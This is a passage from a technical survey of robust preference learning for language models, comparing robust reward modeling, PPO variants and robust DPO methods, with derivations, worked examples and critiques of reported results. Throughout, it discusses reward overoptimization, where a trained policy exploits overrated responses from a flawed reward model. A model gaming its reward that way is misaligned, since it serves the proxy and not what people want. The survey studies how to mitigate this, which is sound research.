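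The gold model is a reward model of the same family as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, and it can't be used to detect where its own judgments differ from what people want. Overoptimization also affects direct methods such as DPO, which Rafailov et al. (2024) found often deteriorate before completing one pass through the data (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*).

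### What accuracy reveals about the trained policy

A robust reward model is usually judged by its accuracy on given responses, but this accuracy predicts performance better in some uses than in others. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark in which the reward model must usually pick the one correct response out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it and used each to choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

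With PPO, a reward model's benchmark score was much less closely related to the policy's performance. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave about equally good ones, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. However, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because their developers had built them from a different base model than the policy or trained them on different prompts.

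Best-of-16 selection moves the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of at most $\log 16-15/16$, or about 1.8, whereas the optimal policy in the example above has moved by 3.2, and a long run of reinforcement learning can go much further. A benchmark of fixed responses resembles best-of-16 selection more than reinforcement learning. If a spread of almost 19 points makes so little difference to PPO, the 0.6 points that worst-case training added on the original RewardBench are very weak evidence about the policy it would produce.

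It also matters whose responses are used to measure accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. Some comparisons used responses from the policy about to be trained, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. A stronger reward model labeled all the comparisons.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
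|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

The reward model with the best accuracy on the public data was the least accurate on the policy's own responses, so a developer who chose by public-data accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one. Reward models like this one improved the policy little and tended to cause overoptimization.

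The last column gives the reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards spread over responses that the policy is likely to write. If nearly all of them get the same score, the policy learns slowly, even when the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. They also compressed the differences in the true reward without changing its ranking, which reduced the variance to 0.11. Training with this perfectly accurate reward raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. On UltraFeedback, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed reward, which combines perfect accuracy with low variance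 by design, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

Worst-case training may reduce reward variance, the spread between a reward model's scores, because a model that scores all responses alike has a fairly low worst-case loss. Smaller differences between scores would slow reinforcement learning and make overoptimization look milder. Halving every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$. In the example, lowering the learned reward from 6 to 3 reduces the probability of the uncovered response from 0.80 to 0.17, and a developer could get the same protection by doubling $\beta$. To show that a robust reward model offers more than this, an experiment would first need to put all the rewards on a common scale, as Razin and colleagues did.

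Newer kinds of reward model have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment instead of producing only a number. The two performed similarly on three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed in its average score across general, science, programming and instruction-following tasks. Although this is only one pair of models, their benchmark scores did not predict the very large difference between the policies.

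### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

If the trouble comes from the policy leaving the region where the reward model is accurate, developers can move that region along with it. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and suppose each stage follows the same curve from its beginning. The final gold score is then

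$$d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

which is $b\,d\log k$ higher than without refitting. The gain grows only logarithmically, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. It also assumes fresh judgments of the current policy's responses at each stage.

The method of Ackermann and colleagues, off-policy corrected reward modeling, instead reweights the old comparisons. Each gets the importance weight

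$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy that generated the responses in the data. These weights are meant to match the specific reweighting of the data that reinforcement learning has produced, however large it is, whereas a robust loss covers every reweighting close to the original data.

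With unlimited data, the weighted loss leads to the best available reward model for the current policy, provided that every response the policy might write has some chance of appearing in the data. Language models meet this condition because they give every response a nonzero probability, but a finite data set can still miss an overrated response. In the example, a comparison between the overrated response and another one would get a weight of 16, and a comparison without it would get 0.04. If no comparison contains the overrated response, every comparison for this prompt gets a weight of 0.04, and none of them corrects that response's reward.

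Large weights also make the estimate noisy, because a few comparisons can dominate it. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power 0.001. A comparison a million times as likely under the current policy as under the old one then gets at most 1.4% more weight than a comparison equally likely under both. They used the full weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model. In that problem, ordinary training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, while three rounds with refitting came close to the optimum.

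The language-model results are still good. The gain with a one-billion-parameter summarizer also appeared with other models. With Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 80.5% to 89.6%, and with a 6.9-billion-parameter model it rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the training labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. On a chatbot data set, the gains were only three or four points.

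Nearly uniform weights seem unlikely to produce most of this improvement. Each refit also moves the starting point of the KL penalty and resets the part of PPO that predicts future rewards. In a single run, one refit reached 68.6%, just one percentage point above the change to the KL penalty alone. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, though less than the full method. The experiments therefore support training in stages more strongly than correcting for distribution shift.

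### A worst case over prompts

Mandal and colleagues put an adversary into the second stage as well. After fitting the robust reward model $\hat r$, they look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,D)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This adversary chooses the mix of prompts, but the policy still generates the responses and $\hat r$ still scores them. The calculation therefore assumes the learned reward is correct.

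In each training step, the policy answers a minibatch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the adversary moves weight from the prompts with the highest penalized scores to the one with the lowest. In the uncovered-response example, the optimal policy's expected reward minus the KL penalty is 1.6. If every response to a second prompt has a learned reward of 0, that prompt's value is 0, so the adversary moves weight to it from the first prompt. This may slow the exploitation of the overrated response, since a prompt without weight contributes nothing to the update. Any such benefit is accidental, because the adversary would also move weight away from the first prompt if the response were excellent and deserved its high reward.

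A policy flexible enough to treat each prompt separately would gain nothing from the second adversary, because the ordinary optimal policy already achieves the highest possible value on every prompt, and therefore on every mix of prompts. Worst-case weights can help only when improving the policy on some prompts leaves less model capacity or training time for others.

Mandal and colleagues prove that a version based on natural policy gradients, a relative of PPO, converges quickly for a simple class of policies. Their theorem assumes that every prompt in a minibatch keeps some minimum weight, and the minibatch size it requires grows with the inverse square of that minimum. But a total variation adversary removes all weight from the highest-valued prompt once the radius reaches $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts in the minibatch. At a radius of 0.2, five prompts are enough for this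 to happen. The required minibatch size is then infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover the radii in the experiments.

### Results with robust PPO

For the experiments, Mandal and colleagues switched to PPO and multiplied its rewards and advantages (estimates of how much better a response is than expected) by the adversary's weights. They trained Gemma-2B-it on 5,000 examples, which took about ten minutes on eight GPUs, compared with six hours for each reward model. The table shows the percentage of examples on which the trained policy favored the better response. The last two columns come from single runs on RewardBench, with scores for the six programming languages averaged.

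| Radius in both stages | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.9 ± 0.5 | 59.9 ± 0.3 | 14.1 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 61.6 ± 1.0 | 38.3 | 73.5 |
| 0.2 | 66.2 ± 0.7 | 59.5 ± 0.4 | 17.4 | 80.0 |
| 0.4 | 67.1 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.3 | 15.2 | 80.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.9 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 0.2 | 16.1 | 79.7 |
| 0.8 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 59.6 ± 0.4 | 32.2 | 68.7 |
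| 1.0 | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 44.5 | 67.2 |

At a radius of 0.1, the best of the six radii, the score on HHH-Alignment rises by 1.2 points and the score on MT-Bench by 1.7. These gains are about 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors, if the margins are standard errors from independent runs. At the other five radii, these scores change by between −0.7 and +1.0 points. On new examples from the training collection, no radius changes accuracy by more than half a point.

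The RewardBench average rises from 48.7 to 52.3 at a radius of 0.1, mostly because of mathematics. But at the three radii where the mathematics score improves most, the programming score falls. Both scores move toward 50%, the score expected from guessing, and the mathematics score had much more room to improve this way. A policy that had become less consistent in its preferences would show the same pattern.

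These tests also can't detect overoptimization. Mandal and colleagues count an example as correct if the policy gives the better of two ready-made responses a higher probability than the worse one. Nobody judges the policy's own responses, which is where an overrated one would appear. The measure also depends on length, since every additional token lowers a response's probability. This may partly explain why ordinary training scores only 14% in mathematics, far below chance.

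The results also don't separate the effects of the two adversaries. Each robust policy was trained with a robust reward model of the same radius, so a gain could come from either stage. Separating them would require testing a robust reward model with ordinary PPO and an ordinary reward model with robust PPO.

The reinforcement learning run used only 5,000 examples, so the reward model may have had little effect on the policy. Robust reward models were far less accurate at a radius of 1.0 than at 0.2, yet the policies trained at these two radii differ by only 0.2 points on HHH-Alignment and 0.1 on MT-Bench. Alternatively, the policy at 1.0 may have trained with one of the better reward models, since they varied greatly between runs at that radius. If the run was too short for a bad reward model to harm the policy, it can't show whether a robust one prevents that harm.

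### Reweighting sampled responses

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies a similar idea to Reinforced Token Optimization, a method that rewards individual tokens. This method first trains a policy with DPO. It then rewards each token based on how much more likely it is under that policy than under the reference policy, adds the reward model's score at the end of the response, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. PPO trains the final policy on these rewards.

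The adversary reweights the sampled responses in a minibatch according to their PPO losses. With a chi-squared ambiguity set, training minimizes

$$\bar L+\sqrt{\rho}\;\sigma_L$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss in the minibatch and $\sigma_L$ its standard deviation. This equals the worst case as long as no response would need a negative weight, and otherwise it is an upper bound. A second version uses a KL ambiguity set and gives each response a weight proportional to $e^{\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is its loss and the radius determines $\eta$. A high loss means, roughly, that a response scored worse than expected. Both versions therefore push harder against poorly scored responses, and like the robust PPO of Mandal and colleagues they take the scores as correct.

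The evaluation is more informative because it checks answers to mathematics problems against known solutions. Jin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 prompts from one collection of problems and tested it on other collections. The table gives accuracy in percent for the chi-squared version of both robust methods.

| Test | PPO | Robust PPO | Token rewards | Robust token rewards |
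|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 73.2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| MathQA, more varied problems | 43.8 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 44.9 |
| GSM with step-by-step prompts | 75.2 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 83.2 |
| GSM-Plus, altered problems | 52.8 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 57.2 |
| GSM in German | 62.0 | 62.4 | 60.8 | 65.6 |

Worst-case reweighting alone adds at most 0.6 points to ordinary PPO, and token rewards alone add almost nothing. Combining them adds between 4 and 9 points on four of the five tests. Jin and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other, since token rewards give a more detailed signal and reweighting makes the updates more stable.

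Their tests of different radii make this explanation less convincing. At a radius of zero, the method becomes ordinary training with token rewards and scores 73.2% on GSM8K. At a chi-squared radius of 0.001, a response whose loss is two standard deviations above average gets only 6% more weight than an average one, yet accuracy is 78.5%, which accounts for 5.3 of the 6.7 points gained. Either a tiny amount of reweighting has a surprisingly large effect, or much of the gain comes from something else, such as variation between runs. All the runs used one random seed, and two results reported for the same radius on the step-by-step test, 83.2% and 82.0%, differ by 1.2 points.

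## Putting the worst case into the DPO loss

On the direct route there is no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy still learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Mandal and colleagues therefore apply the same total variation ball to the DPO loss. Let the margin

$$m_\pi=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

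be the amount by which the implicit reward of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one. Robust DPO then solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,D)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim Q}\big[-\log\sigma(m_\pi)\big]$$

Other versions of robust DPO keep this min-max form and change what the adversary may do.

### One training step

A step works as in robust reward modeling, except that the losses come from the policy's own margins. Once the adversary has chosen the weights $q_i^\star$ for the minibatch, the policy's parameters $\theta$ change by

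$$\eta\,\beta\sum_i q_i^\star\,\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\Big]$$

Each comparison pushes up its preferred response relative to its rejected one, and the adversary sets only the weight of each comparison. At the first step, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero, every loss is 0.69, and all choices of weights give the same average loss. The adversary can increase that average only once the margins differ across comparisons.

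For policies that are log-linear in fixed features, Mandal and colleagues prove convergence at the same rate as for linear reward models. The required minibatch also grows with the square of a quantity that includes $\beta J$, where $J$ is the largest log ratio between the reference probabilities of two compared responses. $J$ can be very large for language models. If each token has a log probability of about −1, a response 100 tokens longer than the other gives $J\approx 100$. The proof closely follows the one for reward models and has the same gap.

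### Results on 400,000 comparisons

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it with this loss on the same 400,000 comparisons as their reward models. The table shows preference accuracy in percent on new examples from the training collection and on two other data sets.

| Radius | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60.9 ± 0.02 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 0.05 |
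| 0.1 | 61.3 ± 0.02 | 68.9 ± 0.2 | 61.9 ± 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 ± 0.02 | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 62.5 ± 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 69.3 ± 0.3 | 64.1 ± 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.6 | 62.5 ± 0.5 |

MT-Bench accuracy rises from 61.1 to 64.4 at a radius of 0.4, and HHH-Alignment accuracy rises from 69.2 to 70.6 at 0.8. Both gains exceed three standard errors, if the reported margins are standard errors, and both scores are higher than robust PPO's best. But the best radius differs between the two data sets, and a developer who picked 0.4 for MT-Bench would have lost 0.7 points on HHH-Alignment. A radius of 0.8 improves all three columns, while 1.0 lowers HHH-Alignment accuracy by almost five points.

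In the first column, accuracy on the training collection rises with every increase in the radius, even at 1.0, where only the hardest comparison in each minibatch counts. This is surprising because worst-case training normally lowers average performance somewhat. Accuracy doesn't always track loss, but the 3.6-point gain can't come from protection against a shift, because this column has no shift. Ordinary DPO may have learned too little, since it reached only 61% where guessing gives 50%. Extra weight on hard comparisons, which have the largest gradients, may have sped up learning. Training ordinary DPO for longer, or with a larger step size, would test this explanation.

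### Softer weights and altered examples

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) defines the ambiguity set over the whole comparison, including the prompt, both responses and the label. It offers two methods, each using a different distance between distributions.

KLDPO uses the KL divergence and weights each comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss and a lower temperature $\tau$ corresponds to a larger radius. On the four comparisons from the first example, with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5, a temperature of 1 gives D half the weight and A 12%. The total variation adversary with a radius of 0.25 also gave D half the weight, but it gave A none. The experiments use much lower temperatures, from 0.1 down to 0.005. At 0.1, D would get 99.97% of the weight. At 0.005, a comparison whose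 loss is only 0.01 higher than another's gets more than seven times its weight. Unless the losses are nearly equal, KLDPO at these settings trains almost entirely on the hardest comparison in each batch.

WDPO uses Wasserstein distance, so its adversary may alter the comparisons themselves. Searching over all altered texts is impractical, and Xu and colleagues replace the worst case by a penalty on how sharply the loss reacts to small changes in a comparison $z$:

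$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\rho_0\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\|\nabla_z\,\ell(z;\theta)\|^2}$$

This approximation is accurate when the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, so it covers small alterations better than large ones. It also needs a lot of computing power, and Xu and colleagues had enough to run only KLDPO on their largest model.

For log-linear policies, they bound the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal robust ones. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. They leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

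In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 on comparisons labeled by a reward that mixed two emotions, mostly fear with a little anger, and then tested it on rewards with more and more anger. DPO did best near the training mix and got worse as the preferences shifted toward anger, while both robust versions stayed fairly level. In a second experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of quality measures such as truthfulness and complexity. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures used for testing, three of which were not used in training.

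The largest gains that Xu and colleagues report are harder to credit. On general benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO raised instruction following from DPO's 62% to 75% and hard mathematics from 3% to as much as 24%, while multistep reasoning fell from 44% to 36% or lower. But when Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO, using labels from the same reward model, it scored 75.4% on instruction following and 19.5% on hard mathematics. Their training data differed, so the comparison is loose, but a mathematics score of 3% suggests that Xu and colleagues' DPO run damaged the model and that KLDPO mainly avoided the damage.

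### An adversary that changes only the label

Prompts and responses are in the developer's hands, while human judgment stays uncertain however much data one collects. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, conclude from this that the adversary should change only the label. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first response in a pair. The adversary may replace it by any probability $p$ with

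$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho$$

The worst choice has a closed form. If the policy favors the first response, the adversary lowers $q$ by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$; otherwise it raises $q$ by the same amount, stopping at 0 or 1. Reversing a label changes the DPO loss by exactly the size of the margin, so the robust loss equals the ordinary loss plus the size of the adversary's change in $q$ times the absolute margin, which takes almost no extra computation.

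Suppose an estimated 70% of people prefer the first response and the radius is 0.1. The adversary lowers the probability to about 56%, which reduces the target margin from 0.85 in ordinary DPO to 0.22 in DPO-PRO. If the estimate lies between roughly 35% and 65%, the best margin is zero, and the policy should learn nothing from the pair.

Most human comparisons have a single yes-or-no label, which sets $q$ to 0 or 1. The adversary can't change $q$ at those values, so DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. To get any protection, developers must collect several votes per pair, soften the labels by hand, or take $q$ from a language model or a reward model. Kim and colleagues used the reward model Eurus-7B in their main experiment, which brings back the separate model that DPO had removed.

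In that experiment, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was trained on UltraFeedback prompts, and preferences were reversed with probability 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The table shows the percentage of the trained policy's responses that beat the preferred response in the data, first according to a reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | No noise | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
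| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but at a noise level of 0.3 it loses to DPO on both measures. It wins on both only at 0.6, where most of the labels are wrong and a method does well by learning less from them. This is an advantage only for a developer who suspects that the labels are worse than random.

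In a second task, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote reward functions for a maternal health program in which workers can call only some of the enrolled women each week. DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons after training on clean labels and 63.9% after training with noise of 0.3, while DPO fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Noise should not nearly double a method's win rate, so much of the difference between methods on this task may also be due to chance.

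*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends label uncertainty from pairs to rankings of several responses. It reports gains mainly when the corruption is severe and affects the top of the ranking.

### Groups, prompts and labels

An adversary that picks single comparisons is drawn to mistakes. One that can only reweight whole groups of comparisons is less exposed, because random mistakes average out within a group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the DPO loss of the worst-off group:

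$$\min_\pi\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;D_g)$$

$D_g$ holds the comparisons from group $g$, which may be a nationality, a team or a subject area. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, so it needs no radius. Each training step draws a comparison, raises the weight of its group according to the loss, rescales the group weights to sum to one, and updates the policy with the new weight. Groups whose losses stay high gain more weight over time.

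This method is the direct counterpart of MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), which fits a reward model to each subpopulation and trains a policy for the one with the lowest expected reward. MaxMin-RLHF infers the subpopulations from the data, whereas Ramesh and colleagues need to know them in advance. They add the group's name to the prompt so the policy can give different groups different answers. On survey data about global opinions, their method improved results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the differences between groups. They acknowledge that it can lower average performance.

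TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, combines a group adversary with one for prompts and one for labels, each with its own radius. A training step has three parts:

- For each comparison, several small gradient steps shift the numerical representation of the prompt so as to raise the loss, with a penalty on large shifts. The two responses stay fixed.
- The group adversary moves weight toward groups with high losses.
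- The policy is updated on the altered prompts with the new group weights.

The label adversary may reverse up to a fraction $\rho^S$ of each label, which adds $\rho^S\max(m,0)$ to the loss. In ordinary DPO, a larger margin $m$ always lowers the loss. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho^S}{\rho^S}$, which is about 2.9 when $\rho^S$ is 5%. When $\rho^S$ is 50% or more, the best margin is zero. The loss is identical to label smoothing for positive margins and differs only for negative ones, where the policy's ranking contradicts the label.

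Jian and Yang tested each part separately on a benchmark built from emotional texts. They formed the groups by automatic clustering, shifted the prompts with synonyms, and shifted the labels by changing the reward used to judge the responses. The table shows average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Group shift | Prompt shift | Label shift | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
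| DPO | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| WDPO | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| TPO, groups only | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| TPO, labels only | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TPO, all parts | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

The full method does best throughout. But when the labels shift, the prompt adversary adds 2.1 points and the label adversary only 0.4. Altering prompts during training may act as general regularization that helps under any later shift. The benefits also depend on the model. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, WDPO was less accurate than DPO under the combined shift (86.7% against 87.4%), and the group adversary did not change worst-group accuracy under a group shift.

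### Does ordinary DPO already contain a worst case?

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, argue that it does. They start from the problem that DPO solves implicitly, written with a limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\eta$$

This looks like the adversary's half of a robust problem, with the reference policy at the center of a KL ball of radius $\eta$. The solutions also have the same form, since the adversary multiplies each probability by an exponential in the loss and the optimal policy multiplies it by an exponential in the reward.

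However, an adversary chooses the distribution that maximizes the learner's loss, whereas the policy in this problem favors the responses with the highest learned reward. In the earlier example of a response with a reference probability of 0.01 and a learned reward of 6, the optimal policy raises the probability to 0.80. A true adversary with the same $\beta$ would lower it to about 0.00003. If the learned reward is wrong, the supposed worst case produces overoptimization.

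The difference matters for the choice of $\beta$. Wu and colleagues derive that a larger radius corresponds to a smaller $\beta$, so they recommend a smaller $\beta$ when the reference policy comes from poor data. Their experiments support this advice, since the best $\beta$ fell after they added low-quality texts to the data for the reference policy. A smaller $\beta$ lets the trained policy move further from a bad reference policy, but it also weakens the protection against overrated responses. This kind of robustness therefore covers flaws in the reference policy but not errors in the learned reward.

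Wu and colleagues also propose a new loss for mislabeled pairs, Dr. DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one comparison. They describe it as optimizing against the worst case, but the minus sign in the exponent reverses the weights. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs on which the policy already agrees with the label. The four comparisons show the contrast:

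| Comparison | Loss | Total variation, radius 0.25 | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average loss | | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The Dr. DPO loss is 0.53, below the ordinary average of 0.65, so Dr. DPO optimizes for a favorable reweighting. Like trimming and label corrections, it protects against mistakes but serves rare requests less well. Wu and colleagues state a theorem that the loss under any distribution in the KL ball is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes with more data. This can't hold as stated, because the ball also contains the distribution of the collected data, whose average loss of 0.65 exceeds the Dr. DPO loss.

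Dr. DPO handles mislabeled comparisons reasonably well. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and the Anthropic comparisons, it raised accuracy from 63.6% to 66.2% on the original labels and from 55.2% to 58.8% after Wu and colleagues reversed 40% of them. A version of DPO with smoothed labels did no better than DPO in either case. GPT-4 chose Dr. DPO's responses over the preferred ones in the data 61.7% of the time after training on the corrupted labels, but only 56.7% after training on the original ones, so the win rates are less convincing than the accuracies.

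Other groups' results fit this interpretation. Kim and colleagues found that Dr. DPO beat both DPO and DPO-PRO when they reversed preferences with probability 0.3, but did worse than both at 0.6, where agreement with the majority of labels is misleading. Jian and Yang found that Dr. DPO had lower average accuracy than ordinary DPO for both models, with and without a shift.

### A response that no comparison contains

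Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use this example to show what DPO leaves open. The DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

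The loss falls toward zero as the probability of b goes to zero, and c does not appear in it. A policy that always answers a is optimal, and so is one that splits its answers evenly between a and c, the worst response.

The model determines which of them training reaches. Let $\beta$ be 1, and suppose first that every response has its own adjustable score, as in a lookup table. Gradient descent raises a's score, lowers b's and leaves c's unchanged. Now suppose all three scores depend on one shared parameter, which affects c twice as strongly as a and doesn't affect b. This parameter might measure an enthusiastic tone. Raising it increases the margin of a over b, but raises c's score even more. The table compares the two models when both reach a margin of 3.

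| | a | b | c | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| Separate scores | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Shared parameter | 0.181 | 0.009 | 0.810 | 0.05 |

The two trained policies have the same loss, although one gives a good answer nine times out of ten and the other gives the worst answer eight times out of ten. Language models share nearly all their parameters between responses. Liu and colleagues saw the probability of the preferred responses fall substantially in their own DPO runs, so other responses gained probability.

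Reweighting cannot distinguish these policies. They have equal losses on the only comparison for this prompt, so their robust losses on it are equal whatever weight the adversary gives it. With label uncertainty, the best policy no longer drives b to zero, but c is still unconstrained. If the adversary may reverse the label with 5% probability, the best policy makes a 19 times as likely as b, but a and b together can still have 99% of the probability or 1%. A Wasserstein adversary could in principle turn b into c, more easily the more similar they are, but the gradient penalty in WDPO accounts only for small changes around a and b.

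The theorems' assumptions exclude this case. Xu and colleagues, and Jian and Yang, require the comparisons to cover every direction in the space of features, and a single comparison among three unrelated responses covers only one of the two directions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) takes the worst case over rewards instead of comparisons, but its guarantee requires a chain of comparisons that links all the responses, and no comparison links c to the others. Liu and colleagues resolve this case by adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response.

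The two-stage route has no more information about c, but the reward model must give c a score, which reinforcement learning uses whenever the policy produces c. With the true rewards and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy would lower the probability of c from 10% to 5%. If the reward model scores c too high, the result can be as bad as with DPO, but developers can inspect the score, compare it with other reward models' scores, or lower it before it affects the policy.

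## When the two routes give the same policy and when they differ

Robust reward modeling and robust DPO both train against the same kind of adversary on the same comparisons. Under idealized conditions they also lead to the same policy, so a developer could choose whichever is easier to run. When one of those conditions fails, the two methods can lead to different policies, and which method does better depends on which condition failed.

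### The same loss in two notations

For an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions over comparisons, the robust reward-model loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\,\mathcal{U}}_R(r)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Now put the implicit reward $r_\pi=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of $r$. The difference inside the brackets becomes the margin $m_\pi$, and the result is the robust DPO loss:

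$$\mathcal{L}^{\,\mathcal{U}}_R(r_\pi)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[-\log\sigma(m_\pi)\big]$$

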